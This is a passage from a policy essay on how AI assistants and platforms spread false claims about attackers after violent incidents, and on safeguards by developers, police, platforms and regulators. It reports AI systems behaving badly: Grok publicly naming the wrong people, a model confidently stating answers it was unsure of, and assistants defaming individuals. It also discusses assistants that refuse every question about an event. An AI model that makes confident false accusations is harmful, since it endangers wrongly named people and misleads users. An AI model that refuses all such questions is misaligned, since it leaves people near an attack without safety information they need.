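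None of the answers warns the user against prejudice or explains how misinformation works. The user asked a factual question, perhaps because they doubted the rumour. The answers also leave out crime statistics and earlier attacks by asylum seekers, which the user can ask about separately.

### Why a public reply bot needs stricter rules

A few of Grok's public replies reach a large audience. According to The Independent, Grok's false claim about the Metropolitan Police video of a London march drew two million views. In a private chat, the same error would have reached one person at first.

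A larger audience increases both the benefit of a correct answer and the harm of a wrong one, but when the answer names a suspect, the harm grows faster. Two million people gain very little from learning the right name an hour early, while a wrong name can put someone in danger if even one of them is violent. The person who tags the bot may also be the accuser, seeking confirmation to show others.

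While an event is unfolding, a public reply bot should name a private person only if an official source has done so, even if several news outlets have already named them. It should not identify anyone from a picture. If the bot makes an error, the company should attach the correction to the original reply and notify everyone who shared it, rather than post the correction in a different thread, as Grok did with its correction about Hill.

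The bot should still answer. A public reply that the police have not named anyone can slow a rumour in the thread where it is spreading, and X users already ask Grok to rebut claims that a shooting was staged. Stricter rules for accusations would still allow such replies. They would not need a separate model, since a company can change the instructions for each product. OpenAI's Model Spec allows some rules to vary by product.

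### A warning about unfolding incidents

The Independent reports that the Turing Institute's researchers, in their February 2026 report, recommend a simpler measure, a pop-up warning that users cannot rely on a chatbot's results while an incident is unfolding. Horton describes the measure as prominent warnings when users ask about unfolding events. The researchers also want chatbots to pass on authoritative information during a crisis.

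A pop-up warning is easy to add and would appear even when the model was confidently wrong. But the same warning would appear above an answer that names the wrong suspect and above an accurate report that the police have named nobody, so users who took it literally would distrust both. It could also be cropped out of a screenshot.

ChatGPT already has a general disclaimer asking users to check important facts, but people who see it every day probably stop noticing it. Research on web browsers suggests that whether people heed a warning depends heavily on its design and history. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked past about 70 per cent of the warnings about a website's security certificate, but only about a quarter of those about malware and phishing. Certificate warnings were often false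 alarms, which may be why people ignored them. If only one crisis warning in 22 concerned a real attack, users would soon have the same reason to ignore crisis warnings.

The proposed pop-up differs from a browser warning, though, because it is meant to make people doubt what they are about to read rather than turn back from a website. The medical search experiment is a closer comparison, and its banner about evolving information did not make people warier of false results. The "Unverifiable" verdicts in the headline experiments worked better, perhaps because they were about a particular claim rather than the whole page.

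A better warning would be specific, such as "This attack happened 40 minutes ago, and police have not identified anyone", with a link to the police page. A company could test it by showing a general warning to some users, the specific one to others and no warning to the rest. It could then ask all three groups what they believed about the attacker and whether they had passed it on.

### What developers have published

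Several of OpenAI's rules apply to attacks, even where the examples concern other subjects. They call for more caution and clearer expressions of uncertainty when a wrong answer could cause serious harm, and for leaving out uncertain details that the answer doesn't need. An attacker's supposed religion is often such a detail. The rules also list as a risk inaccurate and damaging information about a person that "may get amplified through social media". Another rule forbids giving out people's private information even if it is already online, which should cover the home address of someone a crowd has accused.

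Those details come from the October 2025 version. The August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and the clarification about premises.

OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present tests that measure how closely OpenAI's models follow these rules. Questions about an attack with no known suspect would be a useful part of any such test, with each answer marked against what was public at the time.

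Anthropic's policy governs what users do. It bans them from spreading misleading information about a person or an event, using Claude for facial recognition, and unmasking anonymous people to harass them. It also requires a qualified person to review some of Claude's recommendations in 11 high-risk areas, including medicine and credit but not news. The policy does not cover how Claude should answer questions about breaking news. A user who sincerely asks who carried out a stabbing breaks no rule, even if Claude's answer is false.

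The system prompt could contain such instructions, but outsiders can't see every version of it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search turned on matter most after an attack.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 also show how a rule about uncertainty can fail. The company found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made up facts slightly more often. An instruction to express doubt is therefore weaker than a check outside the model, such as software that blocks a name until it appears on a police or court page.

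Google sometimes withholds its AI summaries of breaking news, while xAI's Grok almost always gives a verdict.

### The cost of too much caution

Someone near an attack may ask an assistant whether the attacker is still free, which roads the police have closed or where to collect a child from school. An assistant that refuses every question about the event would fail them when they most need an answer. OpenAI includes easy access to trustworthy "safety-critical information" among its highest principles for ChatGPT.

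The formula for naming a suspect also shows why safety warnings need a lower threshold. Suppose failing to mention a real danger is 20 times as bad as causing an unnecessary detour. L is then 1/20, and a warning is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds about 5 per cent. The assistant can pass on an early report of gunfire near a station, clearly marked as unconfirmed, but it would need near certainty to name the gunman. The warning should give the location and leave out any guess about the attacker's ethnicity or religion, which would not help anyone choose a safer route.

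This exception can also fail. The false claim that there was a second attacker in Belfast was a kind of safety warning, and repeating it could have frightened people or led them to search for the supposed attacker. Once the police had said they were not looking for anyone else, an assistant should have reported that instead.

A refusal also sends people elsewhere, perhaps to the thread where the rumour began or to ordinary search results, which did worse than chatbots in the test by NPR and NewsGuard.

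Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid excessive caution, because users complain about it. In its notes on the March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI cited user feedback and advertised fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats". Most people will welcome fewer caveats when they ask about a recipe or a holiday. But training a model to avoid caveats in general could remove warnings such as "police have not said who he is", so developers should check that the model still includes such warnings whenever they make it sound more confident.

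## Safeguards by police, platforms and regulators

Even an AI assistant that searches carefully needs a reliable source, which in the first hours after an attack is usually a police statement. Police can improve every assistant's answers by publishing facts sooner, and platforms can slow the spread of rumours while police establish those facts.

### What police publish about a suspect

National guidance never stopped police from publishing the nationality, asylum status or ethnicity of someone they had charged, according to BBC News' *Police told they can reveal suspects' ethnicity in high-profile cases*. But forces varied in how they handled this. In August 2025, interim guidance encouraged them to disclose ethnicity and nationality when charging suspects in high-profile and sensitive cases. The guidance aimed to make forces more consistent, according to the College of Policing's *Forces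 encouraged to disclose ethnicity and nationality in specific cases*.

Police Professional's *New guidance on sharing information with the public* (2026) describes the permanent version, which is more cautious. Forces will not routinely confirm a suspect's ethnicity or nationality, but may do so in a high-profile incident if it serves a legitimate policing purpose, which would presumably include preventing a riot.

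If police wait for a charge before describing a suspect, the description can come too late. Merseyside Police announced the Southport charges more than a day after the crowd had attacked the mosque. When the BBC asked her, Diana Johnson, then the policing minister, agreed that false claims could still spread between arrest and charge. The permanent guidance covers several stages of an investigation, so it seems to allow police to describe a suspect earlier, as they did in Liverpool.

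Releasing details about a suspect early can conflict with a fair trial, and if the trial collapsed, the victims' families would suffer for the sake of a few hours of public reassurance. Some details are much riskier than others. A previous conviction could easily sway a jury, while a suspect's nationality rarely bears on guilt. A description may matter if witnesses disagree about who the attacker was. The government has asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, how police could release more information without damaging trials.

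Another objection is that publishing suspects' ethnicity teaches people to connect crime with origin. Mureithi (2025), in *What you need to know about plans to disclose suspects’ ethnicity*, reports experts' warnings that disclosure could put Muslims at risk and deepen mistrust of the police. The risk depends partly on which cases police choose for disclosure. If they mostly publish a suspect's origin when it disproves a rumour, people will learn to assume a rumour is true when police publish nothing.

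Suppose one suspect in five is a migrant, and police publish the suspect's origin in only half of the cases involving migrants but in 90 per cent of other cases. When police don't publish a suspect's origin, someone who knows these rates should raise their estimate that the suspect is a migrant from 20 per cent to 56 per cent (0.10 ÷ 0.18). Police can avoid this by setting criteria for publication in advance and applying them whatever the suspect's origin.

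Police will sometimes publish a fact that makes people angrier, as they did in Belfast. Withholding the suspect's nationality would probably have achieved little, since bystanders had filmed the attack and a court hearing was coming. But police can choose what else they publish and whom they protect. In Belfast they gave the suspect's nationality about five hours before saying they were not looking for anyone else. Putting both facts in one statement would have made the story about a second attacker less plausible. It matters more that police warn the people a crowd might blame, and send officers to their homes and places of worship, before the statement goes out.

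Police need to know where a crowd may gather. The Guardian reported government plans for a national police unit to monitor social media for signs of anti-migrant disorder. Such a unit might have spotted the calls to gather in Southport sooner and passed them to other forces. The unit could also watch people planning lawful protests, so it needs rules about what it may record and how long it may keep those records.

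### Clearing someone whom the public has wrongly accused

Hampshire police have faced the complaint that they did not publicly clear Christi Hill and Tristan Parsons, whom people wrongly identified as officers in the Henry Nowak footage. The complaint is strong because both had received death threats and, under guidance published months earlier, forces were expected to challenge false information that may affect public safety.

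A police force can reduce the risk of exposing the real officers by clearing only people who face threats and ask for help, and refusing to discuss any other name. Its silence about a name would then reveal little, because it would be silent about almost everyone in the force. A short denial also requires almost no resources.

### Rumour-checking by people the community trusts

A denial works only if people believe whoever makes it. Fighting between Pokomo farmers and Orma herders killed well over 100 people in Kenya's Tana Delta in 2012 and 2013. The Sentinel Project, a Canadian charity, set up a rumour-checking service there called Una Hakika (Swahili for "Are you sure?").

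Residents report a rumour by text message or phone call, or tell a local volunteer. Staff decide how urgent it is and check it with volunteers, elders, officials and the police. They then send the result to subscribers in the area. The service can therefore deal with a rumour that never appears on a public website, and send both communities the same information.

There is little evidence that the service prevents violence. What exists comes mainly from the project's own records and from people who used the service, without a comparison between similar places with and without it. The method also takes time, so it suits a rumour that lasts for days better than one like the accusation in Rainpada, where villagers attacked within minutes. Volunteers may also be in danger, as the killing of Sukanta Chakraborty in Tripura showed.

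A small network of volunteers is cheap and doesn't stop anyone from speaking. The main risk of abuse is that a government could use its records to find out who reported what. A charity that keeps few names and doesn't rely on police funding is less exposed to that risk.

### Forwarding limits

After the lynchings in India, WhatsApp reduced the number of chats a user could forward a message to at once. In July 2018 it set the limit at five in India and 20 elsewhere, and in January 2019 it extended the limit of five worldwide. In April 2020 it restricted messages that had already passed through a chain of at least five forwards to one chat at a time. The company reported that the number of these highly forwarded messages then fell by 70 per cent.

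That figure covers recipes and prayers as well as rumours, and outsiders cannot check it because the messages are encrypted. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues, 2019) used data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia to simulate the effect of forwarding limits. It found that the limits delayed a message considerably but could not stop a very viral one from spreading through the network.

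A delay is still useful after an attack, because the police may publish the facts in the meantime. In the earlier example of a growing rumour, lengthening the doubling time from 45 minutes to an hour cut the audience after six hours by three-quarters. It is much harder to say whether the limits reduced lynchings, because Indian police were also making arrests and running public campaigns in the summer of 2018.

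Other product decisions, such as allowing larger groups, can weaken a forwarding limit. In 2018 a WhatsApp group could have 256 members, so 20 groups held up to 5,120 people. Groups can now have 1,024 members, so five groups can hold the same number. WhatsApp has since restricted how many groups can receive an already forwarded message, which partly offsets the increase in group size.

Forwarding limits are hard for a government to abuse because they apply to every message and nobody has to judge what is true. For the same reason, they slow a police warning as much as a rumour. They also do nothing about an account with millions of followers, like the one Tommy Robinson used to post after the Belfast stabbing.

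### Community Notes

X shows a Community Note only after contributors who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. This helps prevent one political side from controlling which notes appear, but agreement takes time, particularly when people are arguing about migration on the night of a stabbing. That helps explain why the notes came so late during the 2024 riots.

Community notes reduce reposting once they appear. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared posts that received a note with similar posts that did not. Reposts fell by about 46 per cent after a note appeared, but by only about 12 per cent over a post's whole life, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposting had happened before the note appeared (12 ÷ 46 ≈ 26 per cent still to come).

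X began letting AI programs draft Community Notes in 2025, which makes notes faster to write, but people still have to rate them. X could speed up the rating by asking more contributors to rate notes on posts that accuse somebody of an attack. Requiring less agreement among raters before a note appears would be even faster, but an organised group could then attach a false note to a police statement.

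A temporary measure would be easier to defend. For the first few hours after an attack, X could stop recommending posts that name a suspect whom no official source has named. Users could still publish these posts and their followers could still read them. X would withdraw only its own promotion, of the kind that put an invented name for the Southport attacker in its list of trends. X would have to decide which sources count as official, and would sometimes stop recommending posts that name the right person.

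### Blocking social media

Governments can also block whole platforms. Sri Lanka blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and other services on 7 March 2018, three days after the riots near Kandy began. The violence subsided over the following days, but the government had also imposed curfews and sent in troops. Many people got around the block with virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location.

The country blocked social media again within hours of the Easter bombings of April 2019 and restored access at the end of the month. Anti-Muslim riots broke out in May, and the government imposed another block on 13 May. Mobs attacked Muslims in several towns that day and killed a man.

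Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) compared protests in India with and without internet shutdowns. Violence increased more from one day to the next during a shutdown than it normally did without one, while the effect on peaceful protest was inconsistent. Rydzak attributes this to peaceful marches needing more coordination than riots, so a shutdown hinders them more. Officials may impose shutdowns where they already expect trouble, which would make shutdowns seem more harmful than they are.

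In the German study of Facebook outages, by contrast, attacks on refugees fell during the outages. Both findings could be right. An accidental outage in an ordinary week removes hostile posts, but a deliberate block during a crisis also shows people that the government is afraid and cuts them off from police statements and messages from relatives.

The evidence for blocking platforms is weak, and the harms are large and certain. Blocking is also the easiest of these measures for a government to abuse. In *Pulling the plug* (2015), the political scientist Anita Gohdes found that killings by Syrian government forces increased during network shutdowns. A democracy that blocks platforms to stop a riot makes it easier for other governments to use unrest as an excuse for their own blocks.

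### Ofcom's crisis measures

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Its *Crisis response protocol* (2026) sets out what certain user-to-user services, such as social media sites, should do in an "extraordinary situation" that seriously threatens public safety. The situation can be local, so a riot in one town could qualify.

A platform should write its crisis plan in advance. It chooses the signs of a crisis to watch for, such as news reports, police information or a jump in complaints, and names a team senior enough to make quick decisions. When the platform decides that a crisis is happening or likely, it sends in the team and can add moderators, search for keywords or review viral content. Large services should also open a direct line for the police. Once the crisis ends, or after 90 days if that comes sooner, the platform records its main decisions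 and whether the plan worked.

These measures are recommendations. DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes* explains that a company may protect users in another way if it can show that its method works as well. Ignoring the measures does not itself create liability, but Ofcom and the courts must take them into account. Ofcom (2023), in a timetable updated in July 2026, scheduled the measures to start in early autumn, subject to the parliamentary process. On 16 November ministers laid further changes to the codes before Parliament. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) presents these changes mainly as protection against child sexual abuse, grooming and terrorism.

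The measures cover false information only if it is illegal or harmful to children, as defined in the Act. A post naming "Ali Al-Shakati" as the Southport attacker would often be neither, so a platform could follow its plan fully and leave the post up. The platform would still have to deal with the threats and calls for violence that came afterwards, which has some value because crowds learn from such posts where to go.

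The gap is deliberate. Early drafts of the Act would have given Ofcom powers over some legal but harmful content, but the government dropped them in 2022. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises Ofcom, supports a narrow approach and writes that overreacting to false information is "perhaps" a greater threat than the information itself. This warning is fair because a regulator with power over legal falsehoods would have to rule on contested facts within hours. After the Madrid bombings, for example, a regulator that trusted the government would have protected its false claim that ETA was responsible.

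Ofcom's plan has drawbacks even within its narrow scope. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Ofcom accepted that moderators may make more mistakes under pressure but still judged the measures proportionate. Platforms do not have to publish their reviews, so outsiders may never learn how many lawful posts the platforms removed. Publishing a short version of each review would help. Ofcom already collects some related information. In October 2026, it announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terrorist content (Ofcom, 2026).

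### Whether the British rules reach AI assistants

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users share content with one another, searches several websites or can generate pornography. Ofcom then limited the crisis measures to user-to-user services because it found little evidence that search services spread illegal content as quickly.

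| Where the false answer appears | Does the Act apply? | Do the crisis measures apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Private chat without web search | Usually not | No |
| Private chat with web search | Probably, as a search service | Not on that basis |
| Grok's reply in a thread on X | To X, but perhaps not to the reply | To X, but perhaps not to the reply |
| A user's screenshot of the answer on X | Yes | Yes, if it is illegal or harmful to children |

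It is unclear how the Online Safety Act applies to Grok's replies, because a platform's main duties under the Act concern content from its users. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, a law firm's analysis, argues that posts from an account the provider controls are not user-generated, whether a person or a chatbot writes them. If so, the law could treat a user's screenshot of Grok's answer more strictly than the answer itself.

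Ministers can now close part of the gap by regulating illegal AI-generated content, using a power that the law firm Wiggin says Parliament added in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. But a polite answer that names the wrong attacker is usually not illegal, so even regulations covering every chatbot might not apply to it. Ofcom could do more by asking the companies behind large assistants to keep a crisis plan and a direct line for the police. A police force could then report a false name once and have the company block it, and Ofcom would not gain any power to decide what is true.

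### The EU's crisis mechanism

Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act allows the European Commission, in a crisis, to require very large platforms and search engines to assess whether they are contributing to a serious threat, take proportionate measures and report back. The Commission can act only on the recommendation of a board of national regulators. The company chooses the measures, which can last three months, with one extension of up to three more.

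Unlike Ofcom's measures, this mechanism covers search engines. It binds only services that the Commission has formally designated, normally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, so a large assistant can easily pass the threshold, but Article 36 does not apply to it until the Commission designates it.

Article 36 also requires that the crisis threaten public security or health across the EU or a significant part of it. In November 2023 a man stabbed children and a care worker outside a school in Dublin, and rumours about his nationality preceded a riot that evening. The Commission did not use Article 36. A riot in one city probably fell short of the threshold, and the Commission, which needs a board's recommendation to act, could hardly have made a decision before nightfall. The mechanism is better suited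 to a war or a wave of attacks than to the hours after a stabbing.

The high threshold has the advantage of making the power harder to use against ordinary protests. For a local attack, the EU relies more on the voluntary crisis protocols that the same law encourages and on large platforms' regular duty to assess their risks.

### Proposals for a British plan

Researchers at the Turing Institute's CETaS want the government to write an AI crisis plan. Horton reports that the plan would set indicators to monitor and severity thresholds for escalating, and arrange in advance how AI companies share data with officials. The researchers also want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, to open channels for companies to warn one another. If one company found that its assistant was accusing an innocent man, the others could check theirs within minutes.

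Full Fact (2026) proposes a new public body, the Information Resilience Unit, to maintain a national plan for information emergencies, run practice exercises and review each emergency afterwards. Major platforms, search engines and AI systems would have to keep crisis plans that fit the national plan and submit them for audit. These requirements would cover AI assistants that Ofcom's measures miss.

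Practice exercises provide some of the support for such plans. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes workshops in which Demos and CETaS had 30 experts work through four imaginary crises. In one, deepfakes falsely blamed a minority for a far-right chemical attack, and people retaliated. Seven priorities emerged from all four crises, including crisis protocols for platforms. Exercises like this are good for finding practical gaps, such as nobody knowing whom to contact. They cannot show how many attacks a protocol would prevent, and experts asked to imagine disasters may overestimate their likelihood.

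A list of contacts, an agreed threshold and a yearly rehearsal are worth adopting anyway, because they restrict nobody's speech. Full Fact's proposal to make platforms promote "high-quality" information during risky periods needs more caution, because somebody has to choose what qualifies, and fact-checkers like Full Fact would have an interest in the choice. A government could also use a crisis unit to press companies to remove accurate but embarrassing reports. That would be harder if every request to a company were published within a few weeks and the unit's emergency role ended automatically after a few days.

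The Independent reports that CETaS also wants Ofcom to look at the advertising money behind false stories. Removing that income would do little about people who are sincerely angry, but it could discourage sites like Channel3Now, and nobody would have to make a decision during a riot.

### Criminal liability for false claims

Since January 2024 it has been an offence in England and Wales to send a message that the sender knows is false, intending it to cause more than trivial psychological or physical harm to people likely to see it. During the 2024 riots a man in Derby made a TikTok video in which he pretended to be running from rioters. He pleaded guilty, and a court jailed him for three months.

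The offence has proved harder to apply to people who spread the false name. Police arrested a woman in Cheshire who had shared it, but dropped the case for lack of evidence. She said she had copied the name from another post. In Pakistan, a court discharged a man whom investigators had linked to Channel3Now, also for lack of evidence.

Prosecutors must prove that a person knew the claim was false, which protects people who believe the rumour they repeat, as most do. It also means the offence will rarely apply to an assistant's mistake, because software has no intentions in the legal sense, its developer usually does not know about the particular answer, and a user who shares the answer may well believe it. The offence can still apply to someone who has an assistant write a fake police statement and posts it to start a riot.

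A broader offence would cover more falsehoods but be much easier to abuse. Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods lets ministers order people to publish corrections, and several of its first targets were opposition politicians and government critics.

### Defamation claims over AI answers

A person whom an assistant wrongly accuses can try to sue the company. Early cases have ended in different ways:

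| Case | False claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A radio host had embezzled money | The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 |
| Battle v. Microsoft, Maryland | A businessman was a convicted terrorist with a similar name | A judge sent the dispute to private arbitration in 2024 |
| Starbuck v. Meta, Delaware | An activist had taken part in the 2021 Capitol riot | The parties settled in August 2025 |
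| Campact v. xAI, Hamburg | A campaign group received taxpayers' money | The court temporarily banned the claim in September 2025 |

Mark Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI partly because the journalist who received ChatGPT's answer did not believe it, and because OpenAI had warned users about errors. Someone in Hill's position would have a stronger argument on the first point, since strangers threatened her. The second point creates an awkward incentive, because a general warning about unfolding events may protect the company in court better than it protects the person the assistant names.

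The Hamburg case is the most relevant to public reply bots, because Grok had made the claim in a post on X. The court treated the claim as xAI's own statement. An order like the one in Hamburg can stop a company from naming the wrong person again, and a court can issue it much faster than it can hold a full trial. But it still takes days or weeks, and the accused person needs a lawyer and a court with jurisdiction over the company.

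Defamation law is useful here mainly because it gives companies a reason to put name checks in place before an attack happens. Very high penalties might lead companies to refuse to discuss suspects at all, even after a conviction. When an assistant falsely blames Muslims or asylum seekers in general, usually nobody can sue, because the answer does not identify a particular person.
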